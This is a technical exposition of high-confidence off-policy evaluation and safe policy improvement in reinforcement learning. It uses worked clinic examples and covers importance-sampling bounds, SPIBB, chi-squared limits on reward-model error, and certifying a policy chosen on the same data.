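*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, by Thomas and colleagues, uses episode weights to compute a usable lower bound on a policy's expected return. In their mountain-car records, the largest possible weighted return was over a billion, but the largest observed was about 316. The Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein bounds both depend on the largest possible value, so they fell far below zero.

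The remedy is to replace each weighted return X with Y = min(X, c) for some threshold c. Truncation never raises the average, so a lower bound on the mean of Y is also a lower bound on the mean of X. The analyst can apply empirical Bernstein to the truncated returns, which range from 0 to c instead of 0 to 1, so c multiplies the last term of the formula. If c is too small, truncation discards genuine reward, and if c is too large, the last term becomes large again. For the mountain car, the best threshold was around 100, at which the last term is only 0.009.

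The theorem requires the threshold c to be chosen without looking at the data used to compute the lower bound. Thomas and colleagues use one-twentieth of the episodes to choose c and the rest to compute the bound. The general form of the theorem allows a different threshold for each record, so an analyst can pool logs from several logging policies. Truncation does not help in the clinic example, because every success on B has the same weighted reward of 10, so there is no long tail to remove.

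Their second experiment used a website-visitor simulator trained on real data from a large company. The policy chose between two classes of advertisement up to 20 times per visitor and received a reward of 1 for each click. The old policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per episode and the new one 0.086. With two million episodes logged under the old policy, the 95 per cent floor for the new one was 0.077, slightly above the old policy's average. With five million, it was 0.0803. Adding a million episodes run under the new policy raised the floor to about 0.081 (the paper prints 0.81, evidently a slip). The floor from Hoeffding's inequality never rose above −22.

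The website had several hundred thousand visitors a day, so it could collect two million episodes within a couple of weeks, but few hospitals or robotics laboratories could. Thomas needed only 100,000 episodes for the advertising result in his thesis, where he combined truncation with a rescaled form of per-decision weights. The new policy's lead was also slightly larger in that result, at 15 per cent instead of 12, so the method was not the only reason he needed fewer episodes.

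### Self-normalised weights

The bounds so far have finite-sample guarantees, meaning that the error probability is at most δ for the number of records available. Many other methods have only approximate guarantees. Their error probability approaches δ as the number of records grows, but it can be higher before then.

Self-normalised importance sampling divides the sum of the weighted rewards by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. In the draw with 120 patients on B, the weights sum to 1,200, and the estimate goes back from 0.84 to 840/1,200 = 0.70. The estimate also always stays within the range of the observed rewards.

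Weighted importance sampling is biased. With a single record, the weight cancels and the estimate is that record's reward, which reflects the logging policy. Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, explain that the estimate shifts from the logging policy's value towards the target policy's value as records accumulate. If the logging policy is better, a floor computed from few records can therefore be too high. They consider this harmless when the floor is used only to check whether the new policy improves on the old one, because the bias pulls the floor towards the old policy's value but not past it.

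*Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2021) proves a finite-sample lower bound for this estimator. The bound corrects for the bias and the spread of the weights by drawing new actions from the known logging policy for the recorded patients. The theorem covers single decisions with rewards of 0 or 1 and assumes that exactly one action is right in each situation. This assumption suits classification tasks but not the clinic, where some patients would recover on either treatment and others on neither.

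### Adding a model

*Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sorts methods for computing off-policy intervals into four groups. One group reweights the records, another learns a model of the environment, a third learns the value function directly, and the last combines a learned value function with weights. The combined estimates are called doubly robust because they are right on average if either the logging probabilities or the predictions are correct.

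For a single decision, the doubly robust estimate adds a correction to the model's prediction of the target policy's reward. The correction is the importance weight times the difference between the observed and the predicted reward. Suppose the model predicts a success rate of 0.68 for B, based on an earlier trial. In the clinic's data, each of the 70 successes on B exceeds the prediction by 0.32, and each of the 30 failures falls short by 0.68. The weighted correction averages 0.02, so the estimate is again 0.70.

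This reduces the variance, because the weights now multiply prediction errors instead of whole rewards. In this example the variance per record falls from 6.5 to 2.1, and the empirical Bernstein floor rises from 0.395 to 0.49. That floor has a finite-sample guarantee, because the logging probabilities are known and the prediction came from other data. A bad prediction would have loosened the floor without making it false. If the analyst also has to estimate the logging probabilities, the floor loses this guarantee.

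For long episodes, people more often use the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. Hanna and colleagues draw n episodes with replacement from the n recorded ones and compute an estimate from them. They repeat this 2,000 times, sort the results and take the value 5 per cent of the way up as the floor. In the model-based version, each resampled set trains a model of the environment, and the estimate is the target policy's average return in that model. Another version computes a self-normalised doubly robust estimate from each resampled set.

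Bootstrap floors are approximate. They are tighter than finite-sample floors but less safe, and Hanna and colleagues call them "semi-safe". In their two test problems, a mountain car and a point that must steer around cliffs, both methods needed far fewer episodes to produce tight floors than bootstrapped importance sampling alone. Error rates stayed near or below 5 per cent except when data were extremely scarce, such as two episodes. Thomas tried a refined bootstrap on a heavy-tailed distribution chosen to resemble weighted returns. Its floors were too high slightly more than 5 per cent of the time, while the finite-sample floors he compared it with were never too high in a million trials.

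A wrong model is a more serious problem because more data do not correct it. In the cliff problem, Hanna and colleagues deliberately used a model that could not represent the true dynamics, and its floor happened to settle too low. A floor that was too high would have produced a false certificate, and resampling would not have revealed the error because all 2,000 models share the same flaw. Hanna and colleagues derive a limit on this bias but find it too loose to subtract from the floor.

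It recommends finite-sample importance sampling when the guarantee must be strict and there are enough data, and the doubly robust bootstrap when the quality of the model is unknown. When the logging probabilities are unknown or the target policy is deterministic, the model-based bootstrap may be the only practical choice. Both conditions often hold with medical records. *PERRY* (2025) proposes two ways to construct intervals from a mix of real and synthetic records.

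### Bounds from the Bellman equation

For long episodes, a different approach avoids multiplying weights. It uses Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the target policy from then on. By the Bellman equation, Q(s, a) equals the expected immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of Q at the next step. Each recorded transition provides a partial test of this equation, whichever policy chose the action.

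Feng, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics*, measure how badly a candidate Q-function violates the Bellman equation across all the records. Even the true Q-function would show some violation by chance, so they calculate a limit that its violation should stay below with high probability, and they keep every candidate below that limit. The floor on the policy's value is the lowest value that any of the remaining candidates implies. The method doesn't require knowing the probabilities with which the logging policy chose its actions.

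The guarantee holds for finite samples if the true Q is in the class of functions searched. If the class is too narrow, the lower bound may be false, and if it is very wide, the bound will be loose. The records alone cannot show whether a class is wide enough. Wang, Gao and Zha (2020) point out in *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that the interval also shrinks slowly. Its width falls with the fourth root of the number of records, so halving it takes 16 times as much data instead of the usual four.

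Wang and colleagues instead weight each state by how often the target policy visits it relative to the logging policy, so the weights do not multiply over time. To get a floor, they find the worst transition pattern for the policy among all those within a certain distance of the recorded ones. Their method has finite-sample and approximate versions, assumes a finite set of states, and requires the logging policy to visit all of them. Both approaches also assume that the recorded state is complete, which importance sampling does not require when both policies act only on what was recorded.

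Sources disagree about whether the minimax intervals that Jiang and Huang built in 2020 are valid in finite samples. Steier writes in a survey that they are, but Feng and colleagues and Wang and colleagues say the intervals don't account for the randomness of the data. If so, a minimax interval can reflect errors in the fitted functions but needs an added allowance for sampling error before it can serve as a certificate.

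Some users have only a few long episodes, such as records from a handful of patients who wear a sensor for months. An earlier guarantee by Hao and colleagues required a minimum number of episodes for each confidence level, and longer episodes could not make up for having too few. *Sparse Additive Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an error bound in which longer episodes reduce both the estimation error and the probability that the bound fails. This requires structural assumptions about the value function.

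### Finding out how many records matter

A log of 100,000 episodes may contain only a dozen that resemble the target policy. The usual summary is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

Kuzborskij and colleagues interpret n_eff as the number of runs of the target policy that would give an equally good estimate. If the policies are identical, every weight is 1 and n_eff equals n. For the clinic, n_eff is 1,000² / (100 × 10²) = 100, the number of patients who received B.

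The effective sample size can overstate how much the records are worth, because the most important episodes may be missing from the log. The formula never gives less than 1, even when the records are worth less than one run. In the coin-tossing example, 10,000 episodes of 20 steps are worth about half a run of the 90 per cent policy. The average weight helps to reveal this problem, since it should be close to 1 if overlap holds. An average of 0.1 suggests that the log lacks the episodes the target policy would usually produce.

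The largest weight shows how much the estimate depends on a single record. If one patient accounts for 20 per cent of the total weight, that patient's recovery or death moves a self-normalised estimate of the success rate by 20 percentage points. In the mountain-car data, the largest weighted return made up about 1.7 per cent of the total, which is high for one of 100,000 episodes but tolerable.

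Actions with no records need a separate count because they don't appear among the weights. Suppose the clinic had a third treatment, C, which the draw picked with probability 0.001. The chance that none of the 1,000 patients received it would be 37 per cent. Li and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error of any estimator, which for "always C" gives a worst-case root mean squared error of at least 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without records of C, importance sampling gives an estimate and a floor of zero, which is uninformative but safe. A model-based estimate depends on an assumption about untried actions. In Hanna and colleagues' mountain-car model, an untried action leaves the car where it is. This assumption kept the floor low, but a more optimistic one would have raised it without evidence.

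An analyst can set minimum standards for all these figures in advance and refuse to certify when the records don't meet them. Refusing, like giving up early on a test, can never produce a false bound.

### Sepsis treatment

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) shows what happens when an estimate depends on few patients. The study used the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Every four hours, for up to 20 decisions, the policy chose one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward, given only at the end, was 100 if the patient survived and −100 if not.

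The learned policy never randomised, so a patient's full-episode weight was zero unless the doctors had chosen the same action as the policy at every decision. If doctors agreed with the policy on half of all decisions, a patient with 13 decisions (the average) would have a one in 8,192 chance of matching throughout, and each test set had about 3,855 patients. Even with 80 per cent agreement, only about one such patient in 18 would match.

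Gottesman and colleagues split the data at random 50 times, learned a policy from each training set and evaluated it on the remaining patients. Without self-normalisation, the estimates varied over a range many orders of magnitude wider than the possible range of −100 to 100. Self-normalised estimates looked realistic, but the researchers warn that the variation in the other estimates is a reason to distrust these as well.

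The model-based estimates varied little and were far too optimistic. The doctors' policy had a value of about 30, and a policy under which every patient survived would have a value of about 50, with later rewards discounted. The model-based estimate for the learned policy was about 70, which would require saving every patient and cutting the average stay from 13 decisions to about seven.

With a self-normalised doubly robust estimate, the learned policy appeared to beat the doctors. Without the model, the spread widened and the advantage disappeared, which suggests that some of it came from the model overestimating the policy's value. The doubly robust estimates for the learned policy, the doctors, random treatment and no treatment had similar medians and wide spreads, so the evaluation can barely distinguish intensive care from no treatment and cannot support a certificate for either.

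The learned policies also tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Almost all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The algorithm had no data on leaving them untreated, so it estimated that this might be better than the options with known poor results. Counting the recorded actions for each type of patient would have shown that these recommendations were unsupported by the data before anyone computed a value.

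## Keeping the policy close enough to the data to certify it

The sepsis policy was hard to evaluate mainly because it rarely matched what the doctors had done. A developer who can still change a policy can instead train one that stays closer to the records and certify that one. Policy regularisation does this by adding a constraint or penalty that keeps the learned policy near a reference policy or the data.

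### What distance costs

When overlap holds, importance weights average 1. The chi-squared divergence of a target policy π from the logging policy π_b is the variance of those weights:

χ²(π‖π_b) = E[(w − 1)²] = E[w²] − 1, averaging over the logged data.

The mean squared weight is therefore 1 + χ². If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the variance of the weighted rewards cannot exceed this number, so χ² limits the main term of the empirical Bernstein penalty. The effective sample size of N records is about N/(1 + χ²).

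A policy that chooses B with probability q can be evaluated on the clinic's 1,000 records, in which B succeeded for 70 of 100 patients and A for 450 of 900. The weights are 10q for patients who received B and (1 − q)/0.9 for patients who received A, and the estimated value is 0.5 + 0.2q. The table gives the 95 per cent floors for these records and, in a second column, for 10,000 records in the same proportions.

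| q | Mean squared weight | Estimated value | Floor, 1,000 records | Floor, 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (current policy) | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.468 | 0.506 |
| 0.2 | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.472 | 0.522 |
| 0.3 | 1.44 | 0.56 | 0.468 | 0.537 |
| 0.5 | 2.78 | 0.60 | 0.451 | 0.562 |
| 1 (always B) | 10.00 | 0.70 | 0.395 | 0.622 |

With 1,000 records, the highest floor belongs to q = 0.2, although B looks much better than A. Moving from there to "always B" raises the estimate by 0.16 but the penalty by 0.24. With 10,000 records, "always B" has the highest floor. A distance limit that suits a small log would waste a large one, so the constraint should loosen as data grow. (Each floor is valid for a q fixed in advance, and picking the best row afterwards has a cost of its own.)

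In long episodes the limit must be much tighter, because 1 + χ² multiplies from step to step. To keep the mean squared weight below 2 over 20 steps, each step can have a χ² of at most about 0.035. If the logging policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, the new policy can then choose either action at most about 59 per cent of the time.

### Clipping the weights

Suppose the clinic gives B with probability 0.1 to most patients, but with probability 0.001 to the 1 per cent who have kidney disease. For "always B", the weights are 10 and 1,000. The last term of the empirical Bernstein formula grows with the largest possible weighted reward. With 1,000 records, that term is now 8.6, although no value exceeds 1.

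Clipping replaces each weight w with min(w, c). As with the truncation of weighted returns, the analyst fixes the cap c in advance, but clipping limits only the weight. With c = 10, the last term falls to 0.086. Kidney patients now count at a hundredth of their proper weight, but they are so few that the estimate falls by less than 0.01. If B works equally well for everyone, the floor is typically about 0.39, almost the same as without the kidney patients.

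As with truncation, clipping biases the estimate conservatively when rewards cannot be negative, because min(w, c) × r is then never larger than w × r. If harm scored −1, clipping would reduce the weight on harmful outcomes and could make the estimate too high, so the analyst would first have to rescale the rewards to be nonnegative.

Clipping also regularises training, because once a policy chooses an action more than c times as often as the logging policy did, extra probability on that action adds nothing to the clipped estimate.

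### Pessimistic value iteration

Pessimism means choosing policies by a deliberately low estimate of their value, which is lower when uncertainty is greater. Pessimistic value iteration does this one decision at a time, working backwards from the end of the episode. One example is a problem with S states, A actions, H decisions and a single reward between 0 and 1 at the end.

1. For the last decision, average the recorded rewards for each state and action. Subtract a penalty b = √( ln(SAH/δ) / 2n ), where n is the number of records of that pair, and replace negative results with zero. A pair without records gets zero.
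2. In each state, choose the action with the highest penalised estimate. That estimate becomes the value of the state.
3. Go back one decision. For each state and action, average the values of the next states that the records show, subtract the penalty again, and choose as before.
4. Repeat until the first decision.

If the analyst uses a separate batch of episodes for each decision, Hoeffding's inequality shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no estimate is too high by more than its penalty. Every penalised estimate at the last decision is then at or below the true mean reward. If the penalised estimates for one decision are at or below the learned policy's true values, so are those for the decision before it. The penalised estimate at the starting state is therefore a lower bound on the learned policy's value. This holds even though the analyst used the same records to choose the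 policy, because the penalties cover all states and actions at once.

The clinic has one state and one decision. The penalties are 0.045 for A and 0.136 for B, so the penalised estimates are 0.455 and 0.564. The method therefore chooses B for everyone and gives a floor of 0.564. If only ten patients had received B and seven had recovered, B's penalty would be 0.43 and the method would choose A.

The importance-weighted floors were highest at q = 0.2 on the same 1,000 records, so the right distance from the logging policy depends on both the bound and the data. Averaging by treatment works well here because there are only two groups. With thousands of states, many state-action pairs have few records, and the penalties add up over the episode.

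If the penalties also cover underestimates, the learned policy falls short of any comparison policy by at most twice the total penalty that the comparison policy would incur on average. The records therefore need to represent only the situations that one good policy would visit. Steier credits Jin, Yang and Wang, and Shi and colleagues, with developing such results. He adds that when the records miss what the comparison policy does, no algorithm can reliably improve without further assumptions.

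### Copying the current policy where records are few

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, fall back on the baseline policy where data are thin instead of lowering the estimates. Their method, SPIBB, assumes a finite number of states and actions and a known baseline policy that produced the records. ("Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the baseline and has nothing to do with resampling.)

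1. Count the records of every state–action pair, and mark a pair as uncertain if it has fewer than a threshold N∧.
2. Build a model of the environment from the observed frequencies and average rewards.
3. Give each uncertain pair exactly the probability that the baseline gives it.
4. In each state, move the remaining probability to the well-recorded action with the highest estimated value. Re-evaluate the policy in the model and repeat until it stops changing.

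In the paper's example, the baseline chooses among four actions with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and their estimated values are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The estimates for the first and fourth actions are uncertain, so the new policy keeps their baseline probabilities. It gives the remaining 0.7 to the third action, which has a higher estimated value than the second. The fourth has the highest estimate, but the policy cannot choose it more often than the baseline does until there are more records of it.

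The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's value is at least the baseline's value minus

ζ = (4V_max / (1 − γ)) × √( (2/N∧) ln( 2SA·2^S / δ ) ) − G.

V_max is the largest possible size of a return, γ is the discount factor, and G is the new policy's estimated gain over the baseline in the learned model. (The main text of the paper prints the logarithm outside the root, but the proof has it inside.)

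#### The theorem's threshold and the one in use

The paper's main test is a five-by-five grid with 25 states, four actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and a reward of 1 for reaching the far corner. V_max is therefore 1. With δ = 0.05 the logarithm is about 25.6. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 without relying on any estimated gain, the threshold has to be

N∧ = 32 × 25.6 / (0.1² × 0.05²) ≈ 33 million records

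for every pair on which the policy may depart from the baseline. The baseline's value is 0.4 and the best possible is 0.6. Even if the model showed the full gain of 0.2, ruling out a loss would still take about 8 million records per pair.

Laroche and colleagues used thresholds such as 5, 10 and 20. At 20, the theorem allows a loss of 128 minus the estimated gain. No return in the problem exceeds 1, so the guarantee is valid but vacuous.

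The experiments are much more encouraging. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 data sets, trained policies on each and averaged performance over the worst 1 per cent of runs. Ordinary learning from the estimated model beat the baseline on average but sometimes produced terrible policies, even from large data sets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that the log held only one or two examples, and a lucky example made such an action look excellent. SPIBB policies matched or beat the baseline even in the worst 1 per cent, except for slight losses with a low threshold and only ten episodes.

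A competing method subtracts a penalty from the rewards of rarely recorded actions. On average it did as well as the best SPIBB variant, but some of its policies fell below the baseline when data were scarce. The penalty setting also needed careful tuning. The method worked well at 0.003, but at 0.002 it behaved like ordinary learning, and at 0.004 its policies stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, instead of heading for the goal.

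These results are evidence that SPIBB tends to be safe on problems like the ones tested. But neither they nor the theorem at a threshold of 20 guarantees a minimum level of performance for a new hospital's data set. A developer can still train with SPIBB on part of the records and certify the frozen policy on the rest. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) takes this approach for single decisions. Its algorithm abstains where the better choice is uncertain, uses the baseline's choice instead, and splits the data to compute a lower confidence bound on the improvement. In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, it returned a policy worse than the baseline at most 5 per cent of the time.

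A SPIBB policy can be hard to certify this way. If the baseline takes an action 1 per cent of the time in a state with 100,000 visits, the data contain about 1,000 records of that action, which may be enough for SPIBB to choose it every time. Its importance weight is then 100.

### Lowering the data demand

*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the threshold with a budget for changes in each state. Changing an action's probability uses an amount of the budget equal to the size of the change times an error term, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records for that action. With 100 times as many records, the same change uses a tenth as much of the budget.

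One theorem by Nadjahi and colleagues gives a usable guarantee with modest data for policies that, in every state of the learned model, choose actions at least as good on average as the baseline's. In the 25-state grid, limiting the loss to 0.1 gives each state a budget of 0.005. With 1,000 records of each of two actions, the policy can move about 2 percentage points of probability from one to the other. Switching completely from one action to the other takes about 2.7 million records of each. They also prove a bound for a wider set of policies, but it needs an extra assumption about how errors spread through the environment and worsens faster as the horizon grows.

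Hospitals often don't know the probabilities behind their doctors' decisions. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020) estimate the baseline from the recorded action frequencies and prove that SPIBB's guarantee still holds with an extra slack term. In their experiments, using the estimate reduced performance only slightly. The theorem again requires far more data than the experiments did. Keeping the extra slack below 0.1 in the 25-state grid would take about 25 million episodes.

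SPIBB needs so much data partly because of the factor 2^S inside the logarithm. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, quote a newer bound in which the number of states appears only as a square. This reduces the threshold for the 25-state grid from 33 million to about 18 million. For a problem with 118,000 states, it reduces the logarithm from about 82,000 to 31.

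Their own contribution is to use known structure. If many squares of a grid share one slip probability, their algorithm pools the records from all those squares. A separate step removes an action when even its best possible outcome is worse than what another action guarantees. Together, these techniques improved data efficiency by about two orders of magnitude on some benchmarks.

With pooling, one wrong estimate affects every pair that shares it. In some runs the new policy was worse than the old one, and these losses were larger than with standard SPIBB. Raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 suppressed the effect. Engelen and colleagues point out that every loss stayed within the allowed ζ, but ζ was large. In a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors, it was 41 points at a threshold of 200 and 19 at 1,000.

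### Shielding the baseline too

SPIBB's fallback is only as safe as the baseline. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) adds a shield that removes actions with too high a risk of reaching an unsafe state. The user must specify which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities.

The algorithm computes a confidence interval for every transition probability. For each action it then finds the highest risk consistent with those intervals, assuming the safest behaviour afterwards, and blocks the action if that risk exceeds a limit. It also removes the blocked actions from the baseline policy and divides their probability equally among the allowed actions. SPIBB then runs with the filtered baseline as its fallback.

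Galesloot and colleagues tested this on four benchmarks with SPIBB thresholds of 3 to 7 and 1,000 runs per setting. The shield helped most when data were scarce. In the largest benchmark, a Pac-Man maze with 118,000 states, the worst 1 per cent of shielded runs beat the average unshielded run at every data size.

The shield's guarantee covers only the risk from the current state onwards, so a policy that repeatedly takes allowed risks can exceed the limit over a whole episode. In states where no action meets the limit, the algorithm allows the least risky actions, and the guarantee no longer applies.

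### KL and chi-squared penalties

Many training methods penalise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln w under the new policy. Developers can estimate it easily by sampling actions from the new policy and averaging the log ratios. For small changes it is about half of χ², so the two penalties behave alike, but they differ greatly when the new policy moves towards actions the reference policy almost never takes.

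Suppose the reference gives an action a probability of one in a million, and the new policy gives it 1 per cent. The KL divergence is only about 0.01 × ln(10,000) − 0.01 = 0.08, but the chi-squared divergence is about 0.01² / 0.000001 = 100, so 1,000 records are worth about ten runs of the new policy. There is only about a 0.1 per cent chance that the records contain the action at all.

A limit on χ² always implies a limit on KL, because KL is at most ln(1 + χ²), but a limit on KL does not imply one on χ². Chi-squared can also be too strict, because an action the policy rarely takes can make it large if that action is far rarer in the data. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the policy takes such an action with probability 0.01, the action can change the policy's value by at most 0.01, and clipping its weight would give up no more than that.

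The gap between KL and χ² widens over a sequence because KL adds up while 1 + χ² multiplies. A language model that changes by a KL of 0.01 on each of 200 words has a total KL of 2. If χ² is 0.02 per word, the total χ² is about 51.

### Error in a learned reward

Developers often train a language model by reinforcement learning against a reward model, a second network that learned from human judgements to score answers. The language model is the policy, a whole answer is the action, and the reference policy is the model before this training. The reward model may score the reference policy's answers accurately but not the new policy's.

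Let e be the reward model's error on an answer, and let w be the new policy's probability of that answer divided by the reference's. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

E_π|e| = E_ref[ w|e| ] ≤ √E_ref[w²] × √E_ref[e²] = √(1 + χ²) × (root mean squared error on reference answers).

With an error of 0.1 on reference answers and a χ² of 8, the average error under the new policy is at most 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. If the new policy's average score is 0.8, its true average reward is at least 0.5.

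A χ² of 8 corresponds to a modest amount of optimisation. Suppose a developer draws n answers from the reference and keeps the one with the highest score. If there are no ties, the mean squared weight is n²/(2n − 1), so keeping the best of 17 answers gives a χ² of about 7.8. If the developer keeps the best of 1,000, the average error could be as high as 2.2, and that bound is useless if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

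The one-in-a-million action shows that the bound can be nearly exact. Suppose the reward model overrates one such answer by 10 points and is right about everything else. Its root mean squared error on the reference is 0.01. A policy that gives this answer 1 per cent of the time has an average error of 0.1, which is ten times as large, and the bound allows at most 10.05 times. The policy's KL from the reference is only 0.08, too small to reveal the problem. Testing the reward model might also miss it, since a sample of 10,000 reference answers would include the overrated one only about 1 per cent of the time. The error on reference answers therefore needs its own upper confidence bound, which requires a known limit on how wrong a score can be.

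A KL constraint can also support a proof if the absolute error never exceeds some limit M. By Pinsker's inequality, changing the policy then raises the average absolute error by at most M√(KL/2). For a KL of 0.08 and M = 1, the increase is at most 0.2.

### A training aid or a step in a proof

TRPO and PPO keep each new policy close to the previous one, which helps training but doesn't by itself keep the final policy near the data. As Nadjahi and colleagues explain, if the reference moves with every update on a fixed log, the process ends at the same policy as optimising the learned model without constraints. If the reference stays at the baseline, a uniform limit is too conservative because it ignores how many records support each change.

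Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, limit the ratio between new and old action probabilities to between 2 − C and C, for some C between 1 and 2. They prove that repeated updates of this kind never make the policy worse and eventually reach the best one. The theorem assumes finite states and actions and exact knowledge of how much better each action is than the policy's average, so it doesn't account for sampling error or give a lower bound on performance computed from data.

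The same limit can support a certificate if it applies to the distance from the logging policy. The χ² at each step is then at most (C − 1)². With C = 1.1, the mean squared weight over 20 steps is at most 1.22, while with C = 1.5 it could reach 87.

A penalty is weaker than a limit because its strength doesn't determine the resulting distance. Developers can still train with whatever penalty works and measure the distance afterwards. When they know both policies' probabilities, they can calculate χ² exactly for every recorded state and use the frozen policy's actual weights in the bound.

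### When the baseline is bad

A guarantee of improvement is relative to the baseline policy. The clinic's current policy fails 48 per cent of patients, so a new policy that fails 47 per cent could be certified as an improvement. SPIBB can also preserve the baseline's mistakes. If the baseline occasionally takes a harmful action and the log has too few examples of it, the new policy takes that action just as often.

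Laroche and colleagues' results support this objection. On randomly generated problems with a baseline close to random choice, ordinary learning did better than SPIBB on small data sets, both on average and in the worst runs. Only the SPIBB methods were safe when the baseline was close to the best policy, so copying the current policy is most useful when that policy is already good.

A variant of SPIBB can reduce the probability of an uncertain action but never raise it. In the four-action example, it drops the first action, which looks worst, and gives the third a probability of 0.8. This variant was usually safer and performed better in the experiments, but the safety theorem doesn't cover it, because a few unlucky records can make it drop a good action. It also stops collecting data on the actions it drops. Standard SPIBB keeps taking them at the baseline's rate, so they may pass the threshold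 in later rounds, unless the baseline never takes them.

A hospital can avoid accepting a poor policy by requiring a new policy to reach a minimum level of performance as well as improve on the old one. If neither policy reaches that minimum, more cautious training on the same log won't help. The hospital needs records of other treatments, which means trying them in a controlled trial.

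## Choosing and certifying a policy on the same data

Given the clinic's table of q values, most developers would want to pick the row with the highest floor. That floor may be highest partly because of lucky results, and an ordinary bound doesn't account for this.

The hospital's acceptance test allows four failures in 1,000 runs, so a build whose true failure rate is slightly above the 1 per cent limit passes about 2.9 per cent of the time. Suppose a developer has 20 such builds, tests each on its own 1,000 runs and submits the one with the fewest failures. The chance that at least one build passes, and that the hospital therefore receives a certificate stating 95 per cent confidence, is 1 − 0.971²⁰, or about 44 per cent.

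The developer ran all 20 tests correctly, but the claim fails because the 5 per cent error limit applies only to a build chosen before testing, and the developer chose this one by its test results. Comparing the candidates on the same records doesn't solve the problem. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues note that testing two policies on one data set can double the error probability, and training a neural network involves comparing far more than two.

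### Setting records aside

Thomas and colleagues avoid the problem by using a fifth of the recorded episodes to find one candidate policy and the other four-fifths to test it. An ordinary bound is valid because the candidate is fixed before the test. If that bound falls short, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

For each policy, the search uses the training episodes to predict the lower bound that the test set would give. Among the policies predicted to pass the test, it picks the one with the highest estimated value. If none is predicted to pass, it picks the policy with the highest predicted bound. These predictions can be badly wrong without affecting the guarantee, which depends only on the test.

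With few training episodes, the search tends to find a policy that looks exceptional and then fails. A second version is therefore limited to mixtures of a new policy and the initial one, with the proportions chosen by cross-validation within the training set. In an equal mixture, an action that the initial policy takes 40 per cent of the time has a probability between 20 and 70 per cent.

The alternative is to use all the records both to choose and to certify the policy, and apply a Bonferroni correction over the candidates. For the clinic's five values of q, each floor then gets an error probability of 1 per cent. The table compares the remedies on the 1,000 records, using the empirical Bernstein bound throughout and assuming that any held-out records have the same proportions as the full set.

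| Method | Floor at q = 0.2 | Floor for "always B" |
|---|---|---|
| No correction (not valid after choosing) | 0.472 | 0.395 |
| Bonferroni over five values of q | 0.455 | 0.313 |
| Certify on a held-out half | 0.434 | 0.217 |
| Certify on a held-out four-fifths | 0.462 | 0.347 |

In this formula, halving the data has almost the same effect as doubling the logarithm, ln(2/δ). At 95 per cent confidence, setting aside half the records therefore lowers the floor about as much as correcting for 40 candidates. Setting aside a fifth lowers it about as much as correcting for two or three, so it gives a higher floor than Bonferroni here. But the 200 training records would include only about 20 patients on B, so the developer might pick the wrong q. The certificate would still be valid, but the test records would have been used to certify a poor choice.

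The Bonferroni correction needs a finite list of candidates written down in advance. It grows slowly with the length of the list, which enters through a logarithm, but there are so many possible settings of a network's weights that even the logarithm of their number is too large. If the list included every network with 70,000 weights stored at 32 bits each, the term inside the square root would be about 1.6 million, compared with 5.3 for the clinic's five candidates.

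### Adding noise to the selection

A selection procedure that barely depends on any single record can't overfit much to lucky ones. *SNPL* uses this idea to choose and certify a policy on the full data set. It calls a selection procedure ε-stable if changing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. The definition comes from differential privacy, a field that uses random noise to hide individuals' data.

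The method has a baseline policy, a goal to maximise and a set of guardrails, which are outcomes that must not get worse by more than a stated amount.

1. For each candidate, compute a lower bound on its result for every guardrail, and take the worst.
2. Add random noise to that number and compare it with a noisy threshold centred on zero. Keep the candidate if it is above the threshold, and stop after a fixed number of candidates, such as ten.
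3. Recompute the bounds for the candidates kept, correcting for their number and using a slightly smaller error probability to pay for the selection.
4. Among those whose bounds are all above zero, return the one with the best estimate for the goal. If there are none, return the baseline.

With the paper's settings, the adjustment in step 3 reduces an error probability of 10 per cent to about 8.1 per cent, but the bounds then need a correction for only ten policies instead of thousands.

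*SNPL* tests this on a randomised trial at a large technology company that wanted to decide which users to text. About 13,000 records were available for choosing among 2,949 candidate policies. A policy had to maintain user retention and raise messaging costs by no more than 50 per cent. The test drew 300 samples at each of several sizes from these records. With 12,000 records and finite-sample bounds, the method returned a new policy in 99.3 per cent of runs, while sample splitting and Bonferroni did so in at most 34 per cent. None of these methods returned an unsafe policy, judging by the effects estimated from the trial.

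On synthetic data with clearer differences between policies, the ranking of the methods reversed. With 2,500 candidates, *SNPL*'s method returned a new policy in 20 per cent of runs, compared with 54 per cent for Bonferroni and 51 per cent for learning on a quarter of the data.

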